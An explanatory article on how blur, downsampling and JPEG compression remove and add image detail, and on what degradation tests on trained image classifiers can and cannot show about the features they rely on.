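# Blur, downsampling and JPEG compression as tests of what image classifiers rely on

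## What blurring, downsampling and JPEG compression remove

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a label, such as "tabby cat", "pneumonia" or "made by AI". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, trained on large sets of labelled examples until their labels match the given ones. Training does not specify which features of the picture the network must use, so a correct label is weak evidence of which features it used.

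A network that correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat may be relying on the animal's shape, such as its outline and the position of its ears. It may be relying on the striped fur, in which case a patch of fur would work as well as the whole cat. It may also be relying on traces of compression rather than the cat itself. The network can learn to use these traces if the cat photographs in the training set came from a website that compresses its uploads heavily and the rest came from elsewhere. If the test photographs come from the same places, you can't tell from accuracy which of these the network relies on.

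Removing fine detail from a picture might show what an image classifier relies on. In a photo of a cat, a moderate blur preserves the outline but removes the fur pattern and most compression traces, so a researcher can degrade the picture in a controlled way and see how the classifier's answers change. Most such tests use Gaussian blur, downsampling (reducing the number of pixels) or JPEG compression. Each removes different information and can also add something that was not in the original picture.

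Classifiers respond very differently to JPEG compression. Ehrlich, Davis and colleagues tested ordinary object classifiers and two detectors of AI-generated images under the same compression in *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning*. The object classifiers lost some accuracy at heavy settings. One of the detectors fell from nearly 100% accuracy on clean images to around 50%, equivalent to guessing, even at the mildest setting tested. Because pictures compressed at that setting look almost the same as the originals, the detector must have been relying on something other than visible form.

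Two terms keep apart claims that are easy to confuse. A trained model shows *reliance* on a signal if its answers change because the signal changes. A signal has *availability* if it is present in the images and some model could learn to use it, whether or not the model at hand does. Suppose a researcher trains a fresh network on heavily blurred cats and dogs and it gets 90% right. Coarse form was enough for that network, so coarse form is available in the sharp photographs too. A network that learned from the sharp photographs may have used the fur all the same. To find out, the researcher has to alter the pictures and put them to that second network. (Heatmaps, which score each region of a picture by its supposed importance to the answer, are a poor substitute here, since a blur or a compression trace covers the whole frame.)

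### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is how fast brightness varies across an image. Stripes that repeat every 8 pixels have a frequency of 1/8, or 0.125 cycles per pixel. On a picture 224 pixels wide, a common size for classifiers, the same stripes make 28 cycles per image width. The effect of the operations below depends on cycles per pixel, but what a viewer would recognise in the picture depends on cycles per image width.

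Any image is a sum of such stripe patterns at many frequencies and orientations, and the Fourier transform calculates how much of each the image contains. Low frequencies carry the broad layout of light and dark. High frequencies carry what changes over a few pixels, such as texture, noise, compression traces and the crispness of edges. "Fine detail" means these high frequencies. A sharp edge contains energy at every frequency, so removing the high ones softens an outline without deleting it. A low-pass filter is an operation that keeps low frequencies and removes high ones.

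### Gaussian blur

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve,

g(x, y) = 1/(2πσ²) · exp(−(x² + y²)/(2σ²)),

where x and y are distances from the centre pixel and σ, also in pixels, sets the width of the bell. Stripes that go through this average come out as stripes of the same frequency with less contrast. The fraction of contrast that survives at frequency f, in cycles per pixel, is

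H(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²).

A Gaussian blur with standard deviation σ pixels multiplies the contrast of a pattern at f cycles per pixel by exp(−2π²σ²f²). With σ = 2, a pattern at 0.1 cycles per pixel (one stripe every 10 pixels) keeps 45% of its contrast, and a pattern at 0.25 cycles per pixel (one stripe every 4 pixels) keeps 0.7%. Contrast falls gradually as frequency rises, reaching 50% at about 0.187/σ cycles per pixel.

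Blur weakens detail by degrees, and whether the faint remainder survives depends on how the software stores the result. Fine stripes at 0.25 cycles per pixel that vary by 50 grey levels either side of a flat background vary by only about 0.36 of a level either side after the σ = 2 blur. Rounding to whole grey levels then erases them. If the pipeline instead passes fractional values straight to the network, the stripes remain at very low contrast, and the network could in principle respond to them.

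The effect of a blur with a given σ in pixels depends on the size of the image. At σ = 2, the blur halves contrast at 21 cycles per image width in an image 224 pixels wide, at 96 cycles in one 1,024 pixels wide, and at 3 cycles in a 32-pixel thumbnail. The same σ can therefore soften the images slightly in one study and nearly destroy them in another. Blurring an image twice, with σ₁ and then σ₂, is equivalent to blurring it once with σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂²), so a photograph that was already soft when it was taken ends up blurrier than a crisp one after the same blur.

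Software introduces further errors at both ends of the range. The simplest way to build the filter is to sample the Gaussian curve at whole-pixel positions, but *Approximation properties relative to continuous scale space for hybrid discretizations* (2024) points out that for very small σ the weights can then add up to well over 1. At σ = 0.3 they add up to about 1.34 along each axis. Unless the code rescales them, the filter brightens a plain grey area by about 80% and smooths almost nothing. Lindeberg (2023), in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives*, found that kernels sampled this way perform very poorly at fine scales and that a purpose-built discrete version does substantially better. Results for blurs well under one pixel wide therefore deserve some suspicion.

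The opposite mistake is to use a kernel too narrow for the Gaussian's σ. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a set of AI-drafted lecture notes with running code, gives an example using the popular OpenCV library, with σ = 5 and a kernel only 3 pixels wide. OpenCV rescales the weights to add up to 1, giving 0.331, 0.338 and 0.331, which is almost a plain average of three pixels. This average keeps 87% of the contrast of a pattern at 0.1 cycles per pixel, while a true σ = 5 blur keeps less than 1%. A study with this error would report that its classifier tolerates severe blur when it had tested only mild blur.

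Gaussian blur reduces higher frequencies gradually, which avoids adding ripples to the image. A filter that keeps everything below a chosen frequency and nothing above it sounds better suited to testing which frequencies a model needs. But its sharp cutoff produces ripples beside every edge, an effect known as ringing, so the classifier is tested on an image with added ripples as well as less detail.

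### Downsampling

Downsampling an image from 224 × 224 to 32 × 32 reduces the number of pixels from 50,176 to 1,024, about 2% of the original. The finest pattern a grid of pixels can represent has half a cycle per pixel (the Nyquist limit), because each cycle of stripes needs at least one pixel for its bright half and one for its dark half. A row of 32 pixels can therefore represent at most 16 cycles per image width, compared with 112 for the original row.

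If software shrinks the picture by keeping only every seventh pixel, detail above the limit reappears as a coarser pattern that was never in the scene. This is called aliasing. The stripes from earlier, at 28 cycles per image width, get 32 samples. Each sample falls a little less than one full cycle after the last, so together they form a smooth pattern of 32 − 28 = 4 broad stripes. Birchfield demonstrates the effect on a photograph of a brick wall, where keeping every fourth pixel turns the regular rows of brick into speckle.

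Aliasing is especially damaging in these tests because it adds false information to the low frequencies, which the tests are meant to leave unchanged. A classifier that relies only on coarse shape could fail on an aliased image, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it needed fine detail.

Blurring the image before downsampling reduces these false patterns, because little detail above the new limit remains to fold back. The amount of blur is a compromise, since it also dims some detail that the small grid could have held. With σ at half the reduction factor, here 3.5 pixels for a sevenfold reduction, the 28-cycle stripes keep only 2% of their contrast before sampling, and the false pattern is faint. The same blur leaves 29% of the contrast of a pattern at 16 cycles, right at the limit, and 73% at 8 cycles. The 16-cycle limit is therefore an upper bound on the detail that a 32-pixel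 image shows.

Resizing functions make this choice for the user, and it is often not clear from their names. "Nearest neighbour" keeps single pixels and does nothing to prevent aliasing. "Bilinear" averages over the full area each new pixel covers in some libraries, but in others it mixes only the four closest old pixels, which is 4 out of every 49 when width and height are each reduced sevenfold.

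Researchers often enlarge the small image again before they give it to the network. The *input grid* is the number of pixels that reach the classifier, which can be large even when the image holds little detail. The *apparent object size* is the number of pixels that an object spans on that grid. A cat 140 pixels long in the 224-pixel picture is 20 pixels long in the 32-pixel one. Enlarging the small picture to 224 pixels restores the input grid and the cat's 140-pixel length, but not fine detail such as whiskers, because interpolation can only estimate intermediate values and cannot recover the lost ones. When Birchfield halved a test image and doubled it again with OpenCV's standard functions, the result differed from the original by 1.59 grey levels on average, and the sharp edges of the shapes were visibly soft.

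Enlarging a downsampled image can also add detail. Enlarging a 32 × 32 image to 224 × 224 with nearest-neighbour interpolation turns each pixel into a flat 7 × 7 square, and the hard edges between squares add high frequencies unrelated to the photograph's content. Smoother interpolation produces something close to a blurred photograph. Two experiments that both "downsample to 32 and enlarge to 224" can therefore give the network quite different images. If researchers leave the image small instead, they reduce both detail and object size, and the change in input size separately affects a trained network.

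### JPEG compression

JPEG is the oldest of the common photographic file formats and still the usual one. Its standard, the International Telecommunication Union's *Recommendation T.81* (1992), remains in force. JPEG saves space by storing fine patterns less exactly than coarse ones. *Robust Image Identification for Double-Compressed and Resized JPEG Images* (2018) lists the five steps of JPEG encoding in order.

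A JPEG encoder first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and two colour-difference channels, Cb and Cr. It then usually shrinks the colour channels, because human eyes resolve colour less finely than brightness. The widely used JPEG library libjpeg-turbo keeps one sample per colour channel for every 2 × 2 pixels by default (set in *jcparam.c*). This halves the number of values before compression proper and lowers the highest spatial frequency the colour channels can represent from 0.5 to 0.25 cycles per pixel.

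The encoder next cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and subtracts 128 from every value to center the range around zero. From here on, it processes each block separately.

A discrete cosine transform then rewrites the 64 pixel values I(x, y) of a block as 64 coefficients, each the strength of one wave pattern:

S(u, v) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σₓ Σᵧ I(x, y) · cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] · cos[(2y+1)vπ/16],

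with x, y, u and v running from 0 to 7, C(0) = 1/√2 and C = 1 otherwise. The index u counts half-cycles across the block, so it corresponds to u/16 cycles per pixel horizontally, from 0 up to about 0.44, and v does the same vertically. The coefficient S(0, 0) is 8 times the block's average brightness. Nothing has gone missing at this point, since the 64 coefficients determine the 64 pixels. The gain is that most of the content now sits in a few of them. In Birchfield's example of a block across a sharp edge, the four lowest-frequency coefficients hold 83% of the energy.

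The loss comes in the fourth step. The encoder divides each coefficient by an entry Q(u, v) of a quantisation table and rounds to the nearest whole number. The decoder later multiplies by the same entry, so a coefficient S comes back as

S′ = round(S/Q) · Q.

Any coefficient smaller than half of Q returns as zero, and larger ones return as the nearest multiple of Q. In the fifth step, the encoder losslessly compresses the whole numbers, many of which are now zero.

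The standard leaves the step sizes to the user, as Ahumada and Watson note in their work on designing such tables, but it prints two examples, and most software scales those. The example for brightness has 16 in the corner for average brightness, goes as low as 10 for slow patterns and rises to 121, with 99 for the finest diagonal pattern. The example for colour has 99 in 51 of its 64 places. The familiar quality factor q, from 1 to 100, turns into a scale s, in per cent, by the rule in libjpeg-turbo:

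s = 5000/q for q below 50, and s = 200 − 2q from 50 upwards.

Each table entry is then (base entry × s + 50)/100, rounded down, with a minimum of 1 and, for ordinary files, a maximum of 255. Quality 50 uses the printed tables unchanged, and quality 75, the library's default, halves their entries.

Here is what happens to a coefficient of 40 whose base table entry is 99:

| Quality factor | Scale s (%) | Step Q | 40 comes back as |
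|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| 90 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 75 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| 10 | 500 | 255 | 0 |

The pattern survives at quality 90 and vanishes at quality 50. In the row for quality 75, the coefficient comes back larger than it went in, which doesn't happen with any blur. JPEG's effect also depends on a pattern's strength, even at a single frequency. At quality 50 and the same table entry, a coefficient of 40 becomes 0 while one of 60 becomes 99, so faint texture disappears while bold texture of the same fineness may be exaggerated. A slow pattern with a base entry of 11 comes back as 44 at quality 50 and is still present, as 55, at quality 10. "JPEG removes high frequencies" is a fair summary of the average effect on a photograph, but it doesn't describe the effect on a given patch of fur well.

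Even at quality 100, JPEG compression can change an image substantially. Birchfield compressed a synthetic colour image at a range of OpenCV's quality settings and measured the error as PSNR, a logarithmic score on which higher is better. The PSNR was 22.63 decibels at quality 10, 26.53 at quality 95 and only 26.72 at quality 100, which corresponds to a typical error of about 12 grey levels. Rounding with a step of 1 cannot produce an error that large. The likely cause is the shrinking of the colour channels, which happens whatever the quality factor. Real photographs should lose less, because they have less fine colour variation than a synthetic test image, but an "uncompressed" control at quality 100 may still lack colour detail that the original had.

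Quality factors also do not transfer between programs. Ehrlich and colleagues point out that the quality factor is not part of the JPEG standard and is not stored in the file. The file stores the quantisation table instead, and an analyst can often work out a standard quality factor from it. This is harder when a program uses its own tables and scale. *Mapping JPEG compression levels between Adobe Photoshop and GIMP 2.4* (2007) rates Photoshop's quality 12 as no better than 98 in GIMP with the colour channels at full size.

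Studies differ on which JPEG quality factors are realistic. *Determining JPEG Image Standard Quality Factor from the Quantization Tables* (2018) covers only factors of 50 and above, on the grounds that lower ones are extremely rare in practice. Ehrlich and colleagues tested factors from 10 to 90 and concentrated on 10 to 50, arguing that files in consumer applications are often of lower quality than those in research datasets. Rarity alone doesn't rule out using low factors to test what a classifier relies on, since the aim is to remove a signal. But a classifier tested at quality 10 has probably seen few images like that before.

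### Block edges and second compressions

The encoder rounds each block separately, so neighbouring blocks can round to different values, leaving a visible seam between them. At quality 10 the step for S(0, 0) is 80. Since that coefficient is 8 times the block's average, the decoder can reproduce the average only to the nearest 10 grey levels. If two adjacent plain blocks are 4 and 6 levels above mid-grey, their coefficients are 32 and 48. Divided by 80 and rounded, these become 0 and 1, and the decoder reconstructs the blocks at 0 and 10 levels above mid-grey. A difference of 2 levels, which nobody would notice, becomes a difference of 10 along a straight edge. At quality 90 the step is 3, and the error stays within a fifth of a grey level.

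Rounding the coefficients of a JPEG block leaves ripples in the block. Ahumada and Watson describe the error in a single coefficient as an image with the same wave form as that coefficient's pattern, and the errors of all the coefficients add up. A sharp edge needs many coefficients to cancel out precisely, so the combined error shows as ringing around it. Heavy JPEG compression therefore removes the scene's fine detail and adds false detail on a grid of 8 pixels. If a classifier's accuracy falls, either change may be responsible. Comparison with a plain blur helps separate the two, since a blur removes fine detail without adding a grid.

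Compressing a file again with the same table and the same grid of blocks changes almost nothing, since every coefficient is already a multiple of its step. Compressing it again with a different table leaves further traces. For example, the same base entry of 99 gives a step of 20 at quality 90 and a step of 50 at quality 75. If a file is compressed at quality 90 and then at quality 75, the first pass leaves only multiples of 20. The second pass rounds −20, 0 and 20 to 0; 40 and 60 to 50; 80, 100 and 120 to 100; and 140 and 160 to 150. The new values therefore receive alternately three and two of the old ones, and a count of coefficients over the whole image shows an uneven pattern that a single compression would not produce. The first pass can also change where an individual coefficient ends up. A coefficient of 72 becomes 50 if the file is compressed only at quality 75, but 100 if it is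 compressed at quality 90 first.

When an image is saved at quality 75 and then at quality 90, the first save leaves the coefficients as multiples of 50. The second save divides them by 20 and rounds, so the values 1, 4, 6 and 9 rarely appear. The earlier, coarser compression can therefore still be detected after the file is saved at a higher quality.

ImageNet and COCO, two standard collections of labelled photographs, consist of JPEG files, as Ehrlich and colleagues note. Compressing these images for a test is therefore nearly always a second compression, and its effect depends on the first. If one class of images was saved at quality 75 and another at quality 95, recompressing both at quality 75 alters the second class but leaves the first almost unchanged, provided the quantization tables and block grids match those of the first compression.

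Recompressing a mixed collection to one common setting does not make it fully uniform. *LSSD* (2021), which describes a dataset for detecting hidden messages in images, recompresses ImageNet files to a quality near 75 and notes that this removes the variety among files with non-standard quantization tables. The files then have the same tables, but their coefficients can still retain traces of the earlier rounding.

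Cropping or resizing an image between two JPEG compressions changes where the old block edges fall relative to the new blocks. Unless a crop starts on a multiple of 8 pixels, some old edges end up inside the new blocks. Halving an image's width and height moves the old edges from every 8 pixels to every 4.

The order of steps affects the strength of any of these treatments. Ehrlich and colleagues compressed their images before the resizing and cropping that each network requires, and warned that the reverse order would cause a greater, unrealistic loss of quality. Shrinking a 1,000-pixel photograph to 250 pixels after compression discards everything above 0.125 cycles per pixel of the large image, including most of the patterns that JPEG had rounded coarsely. Compressing the 250-pixel version instead degrades detail that would otherwise reach the network. Similarly, a blur of σ = 2 on the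 1,000-pixel photograph amounts to σ = 0.5 after the reduction.

| Operation | Removes | Adds | Settings a study must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Contrast of fine patterns, gradually, by the factor exp(−2π²σ²f²) | Little, if the kernel is wide enough for σ | σ in pixels and relative to image width; kernel size; whether the blur comes before or after resizing |
| Downsampling | All patterns above half a cycle per new pixel | False coarse patterns if no blur comes first; square edges if nearest-neighbour enlargement follows | Old and new size; interpolation method in each direction; any blur beforehand; final input grid |
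| JPEG compression | Coefficients under half a table step, mostly fine and faint patterns; fine colour detail | Block edges every 8 pixels, ringing, uneven coefficient counts after a second compression | Quality factor and encoder, or the table itself; colour subsampling; earlier compression of the files; order relative to cropping and resizing |

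## Degrading the test images of a trained classifier

The simplest test leaves the classifier alone and changes only the pictures. A researcher freezes a trained network, so that its weights can no longer change, and measures its accuracy on a set of test images. The researcher then makes copies of the set at increasing strengths of blur, downsampling or compression, runs the same network on each copy, and plots accuracy against strength. The result is a *degradation curve*. The network, the scenes and the correct labels stay the same along the curve, so any change in the answers must come from the change in the pixels. A falling curve therefore shows reliance on something that the operation altered, though it doesn't show what. (If the shrunken pictures stay small, the objects in them shrink too, which is a separate change.)

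Networks differ in accuracy on clean pictures, so their curves start at different heights. Dividing by the starting height puts them on one scale:

normalised accuracy = A_degraded / A_clean.

Suppose a classifier with 10 classes gets 80% of clean pictures right and 60% of blurred ones. Its normalised accuracy is 60/80 = 0.75. But guessing alone would get 10% right, so the classifier had only 70 points above chance to lose. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, correct for this when they compare datasets:

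chance-corrected accuracy = (A_degraded − A_chance) / (A_clean − A_chance),

where A_chance is 1/C for C classes. The example gives (60 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 0.71. With only two classes, the same 80% and 60% would give (60 − 50)/(80 − 50) = 0.33, so the correction matters most when there are few classes. It also assumes that the classes are equally common. If 90% of the scans in a medical test set are healthy, a network that answers "healthy" every time scores 90%, and that is the floor to subtract.

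### Low-pass and high-pass test sets

An early and fairly thorough example is Yedla and Dubey (2020), in *On the Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-pixel pictures in 10 classes, and adapted a ResNet-101 to Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. (ResNets are a standard family of convolutional networks, and the number counts the layers.) For each dataset they made 18 low-pass test sets with Gaussian filters, using three values of σ and six kernel widths from 2 to 7 pixels. They also made 18 high-pass sets with the same settings, which keep edges and fine texture and discard the broad layout. They did not retrain the networks for this comparison. At the widest kernel, 7 pixels, the accuracies were:

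| Test set | CIFAR-10, low-pass | CIFAR-10, high-pass | Tiny ImageNet, low-pass | Tiny ImageNet, high-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 91.0% | 17.9% | 59.1% | 2.1% |
| σ = 1 | 26.0% | 14.0% | 43.6% | 1.4% |
| σ = 1.5 | 16.1% | 22.0% | 25.5% | 2.7% |
| Unfiltered | 95.0% | 95.0% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses little accuracy at σ = 0.5, but at σ = 1 its normalised accuracy falls to 0.27, or 0.19 after correcting for chance. The Tiny ImageNet network's is still 0.61 at σ = 1, although it has 20 times as many classes. Image size may explain part of the difference. A blur of σ = 1 halves contrast at 6 cycles per image width in a 32-pixel image and at 12 cycles in a 64-pixel one, which is Tiny ImageNet's original size. If Yedla and Dubey blurred the Tiny ImageNet images before enlarging them to 224 pixels for the network, the same σ removed much less of their content.

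The results for narrow kernels look wrong. A 2-pixel kernel blurs less than a 3-pixel one, yet at σ = 1.5 it lowered the Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy more (to 24.0%, against 32.2%). The matching high-pass set for CIFAR-10 should contain little except the finest edges, yet the network classified 93.6% of it correctly, almost as many as on unaltered pictures. Both results could be explained by code that sampled the Gaussian curve without rescaling the weights to add up to 1. The weights of a 2-pixel kernel at σ = 1.5 would then add up to about a quarter, so the "blurred" pictures would be very dark, and subtracting them from the originals would leave most of the originals in place. This explanation is inferred from the numbers, but it is a good reason to trust only the results for the widest kernels, whose weights add up to within 4% of 1 even without rescaling.

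Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) later tested whether some labels depend on fine detail more than others. In *Plug, Play, and Fortify*, they filtered photographs of 30 classes of aircraft, along with depth maps that another network had estimated from them. They used seven low-pass and seven high-pass kernel sizes, from 3 to 51 pixels, on images 518 pixels wide. Without filtering, a ResNet-18 reached 68.1% accuracy. Low-pass filtering raised this slightly at first, to 72.3% with a 5-pixel kernel, then cut it to 44.5% at 17 pixels and 15.4% at 51. High-pass filtering reduced accuracy far less, to 48.3% at 51 pixels. Lu and colleagues conclude that fine-grained classification depends on high frequencies far more than general classification does.

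That conclusion is plausible, since aircraft variants may differ in a row of windows or the shape of an engine, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Lu and colleagues appear to have trained a network on each filtered version of the data, in which case the figures measure availability and are little evidence of what the original network relied on. The two series of filters also don't seem to match. If a high-pass picture is the original minus its blurred copy, a larger kernel leaves more in it, so accuracy should rise with kernel size, but it fell from 64.5% to 48.3%. The aircraft experiment also has no coarse-label control. Classifying the same filtered photographs only as "airliner" or "fighter" would show whether the fine labels made the difference.

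### JPEG compression and compressed slides

Ehrlich and colleagues ran the JPEG version of the test in 2021 on a much wider set of models. They tested nine ImageNet classifiers, four networks that find or outline objects, and seven that label every pixel of a scene, mostly with weights from public software libraries. They measured the baseline curves on unmodified networks at every tenth quality factor and reported fine-tuned versions separately. Performance fell steeply at heavy to moderate compression, and it generally fell more on more complex tasks than on classification. In object detection, most of the errors caused by compression were missed objects.

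Of the two detectors of AI-generated images in the same study, one performed at chance even at the mildest compression, while the other regained its accuracy on clean images once quality rose to 50. Both had been trained with some JPEG compression, and both performed the same task, so the task evidently doesn't determine how fragile a network's cues are.

A scanned tissue slide can fill several gigabytes, so pathologists have a practical reason to draw degradation curves. In *Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning* (2020), Chen, Janowczyk and Madabhushi trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on high-quality slide images and tested it on compressed ones without retraining. Its F score for outlining cell nuclei (1 is perfect) fell from 0.83 to 0.80 as JPEG2000 compression shrank files to 3% of their original size, then to 0.3 with heavier compression.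 Two other tasks, outlining cancer in lymph nodes and finding immune cells, showed the same long plateau followed by a sharp drop.

Chen and colleagues also asked pathologists how much compression they would accept for the same work. The pathologists' limits fell near the point where the network's scores began to drop, which might suggest that they and the network used similar detail. This evidence is weak because only one pathologist judged each task, and the limits reflected what felt comfortable, not measured accuracy. For two of the three tasks, the scanner had also saved the "uncompressed" originals at quality 70, so the baseline images had already lost some detail.

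Ji, Yook and colleagues (*Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency*, August 2026) trained four networks to outline tumours on lung cancer slides, using only losslessly stored images. They then tested the networks on JPEG2000 versions without retraining. JPEG2000 uses wavelets instead of JPEG's 8 × 8 blocks, so it adds no grid of block edges. They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, twice the area shared by the network's and pathologists' outlines divided by the sum of the two areas. A compression rate of 10 means a file one tenth of the original size.

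| Network | Lossless | Rate 10 | Rate 20 | Rate 80 | Rate 80 / lossless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net with MobileNetV3 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| U-Net with ResNet-18 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| U-Net with ResNet-50 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| SegFormer | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

All four networks received the same tiles with the same detail missing, and the best kept 91% of its score while the worst kept 66%. A degradation curve therefore describes a particular network on a particular set of pictures, not how much detail the task requires. Ji and colleagues interpret the results as showing that convolutional networks tolerate compression better than transformers. That is hard to accept because the study includes only one transformer, SegFormer, and the gap between the MobileNetV3 and ResNet-50 versions, both convolutional, is wider than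 the gap between ResNet-50 and SegFormer.

Ji and colleagues also mapped how confident the networks were at each pixel. As compression increased, uncertainty along tumour boundaries rose before the Dice score changed much. Accuracy changes only when predictions change, so it can stay flat while a network's confidence falls. Plotting the network's average score for the correct class alongside accuracy would show this.

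### Lost detail or an unfamiliar picture

The main objection to all of these tests is that accuracy can fall for two reasons. The operation may have removed detail that the network used, or the picture may now look unlike anything in the training set, so the network does badly even though everything it used is still there. For example, a network trained on sharp photographs has had no chance to learn what a heavily blurred cat looks like.

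A control experiment by Burgert and colleagues suggests how large the second effect can be. They cut pictures into an 8 × 8 grid of tiles, shuffled the tiles, and copied only the 2-pixel-wide seams between the shuffled tiles onto the original picture. The seams cover about 12% of the picture and leave the object in place, and a person could easily look past them. On these pictures, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 0.54 of its accuracy, while ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 0.91. Burgert and colleagues point out that the seams interrupt some contours, so a little of the loss may be real loss of shape.

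The objection applies only when accuracy falls. If a frozen network still classifies blurred images correctly, it did not need the removed detail for those images, however strange they looked. A fall in accuracy is ambiguous, but several methods can narrow down the cause without retraining.

A matched high-pass test shows the network only the detail that the blur removed. If the network still classifies the objects correctly, fine detail is enough for it, and its accuracy probably fell under blur because it lost information it was using. If it fails on both the low-pass and high-pass images, the test settles little. Yedla and Dubey's CIFAR-10 network scored 26% on low-pass images at σ = 1 and 14% on the matching high-pass images, against 95% on the originals. It may need both halves together, or both kinds of image may be too unlike its training images. The high-pass images are probably less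 like them, since they are mostly flat grey with outlines. When Yedla and Dubey trained a second network with filtered images added, it reached 90% and 85% on the same two test sets. Each half therefore contains enough information to classify most of the images, but this doesn't explain why the first network failed.

Another check is to remove roughly the same frequencies in several ways. On a picture 224 pixels wide, a Gaussian blur with σ = 1.5 pixels halves contrast at 28 cycles per image width. Shrinking the picture to 56 pixels wide and enlarging it again removes everything above 28 cycles, and so does a sharp-edged filter with its cutoff there. The match is only approximate, because the Gaussian reduces contrast both above and below 28 cycles. The blur leaves soft edges, the enlargement leaves traces of interpolation, and the sharp filter leaves ripples. If accuracy falls by about the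 same amount each time, the likely cause is the missing detail, which is the main thing the three versions share. If accuracy falls much further with one version, that version's side effects are probably the cause.

The wrong answers are also informative. Suppose a ten-class network mislabels 400 of 1,000 blurred pictures. If it labels 350 of those "frog" whatever they show, it is probably giving a default answer to unfamiliar input (unless the frog photographs in its training set were unusually soft and it learned to use blur as a cue for frogs). If it labels blurred cats as dogs and blurred lorries as cars, it can still tell animals from vehicles but has lost the detail that separates similar classes. Ehrlich and colleagues give two examples of this second kind of error at JPEG quality 10. One network detected a nonexistent boat in a region so distorted and textureless that the mistake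 was reasonable. Another labelled a region "skateboard", apparently from its outline alone. On a third picture, a scene-labelling network produced what looked like random patches. These are individual examples, and a proper check would count the errors over the whole test set.

Ehrlich and colleagues also passed the compressed pictures through a separate network that removes JPEG artifacts, then gave the result to the unchanged classifier. This recovered much of the lost accuracy for ordinary vision tasks, but little or none for the two detectors of AI-generated images. The repair network can only replace block edges and ringing with plausible detail, not restore information that is gone from the file. The object classifiers were therefore losing accuracy partly because the artifacts interfered with information that had survived, while the detectors had probably lost the signal itself. These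 two explanations can't be fully separated, because a repair network may also add typical texture that a classifier happens to use.

### Texture, shape and colour removed separately

Blur is relevant to a long debate about whether image classifiers recognise objects by texture or by shape. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified these pictures by texture, while people mostly went by shape. Many researchers concluded that such networks are biased towards texture.

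Burgert and colleagues dispute both the experiment and the conclusion. The texture in these pictures included colour and pieces of contour, and it filled the background, so it covered a larger area than the shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. More fundamentally, a forced choice shows which cue a network follows when two conflict, but the network might follow the more conspicuous cue there and still depend on the other in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues propose weakening one cue at a time and measuring how much performance drops.

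They weaken texture mainly with a bilateral filter, a blur that gives little weight to neighbouring pixels of a very different colour. It therefore smooths the fur inside a cat's outline and mostly spares the outline. Their second method is Gaussian blur with σ = 2. They weaken shape by cutting the picture into tiles and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall form, and a 6 × 6 grid breaks up the parts as well. They weaken colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

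Twenty people took the same test as the networks, on 800 photographs in 16 everyday categories. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and the participants chose from a list of names, which avoids the problem with silhouettes. Burgert and colleagues trained the standard ResNet-50 themselves and took the other networks ready-made. They retrained none of them on the altered pictures. The figures are accuracies relative to the unaltered photographs, without correction for chance:

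| | Overall shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Removing texture hardly affected people. The standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy, so it uses some of what the filter removes, but it lost nearly three quarters when the shuffle broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. The two ResNet-50 rows support the second conclusion well, because the same design is much less fragile with a better training recipe. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, comes closest to people in every column.

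The shuffling result is the strongest evidence that the standard ResNet-50 needs more than texture. Shuffling keeps texture intact inside tiles about 37 pixels wide, so it should have done little harm if texture were sufficient. Some of the harm comes from the seams between tiles, but shuffling did far more damage than the seams alone. With a 4 × 4 grid, the network scored 0.55 on shuffled images and 0.81 on images with only the seams. With an 8 × 8 grid, it scored 0.07 and 0.54.

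The claim that texture matters less than shape is harder to assess, because the treatments weren't equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a nearly identical bilateral filter left 0.52 of the original texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left 0.18 of the shape. A network that keeps 80% of its accuracy with half of the texture might lose much more if the rest were removed. Gaussian blur leaves only 0.35 of the texture, but it also reduces the shape measure to 0.66. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no filter can isolate one feature completely. The choice of photographs may also matter, since a ResNet-50 already labelled most of them with high confidence.

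On the full ImageNet task, with 1,000 classes, weakening texture left an average of 0.62 per class and weakening local shape left 0.24. The texture figure is well below the 0.80 for 16 broad categories, which gives some support to the idea that finer labels need finer detail, although the full validation set also contains harder photographs. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. It mattered unusually little for corn, zebras, spider's webs and stone walls, as one would expect of things with patterns that repeat across the frame.

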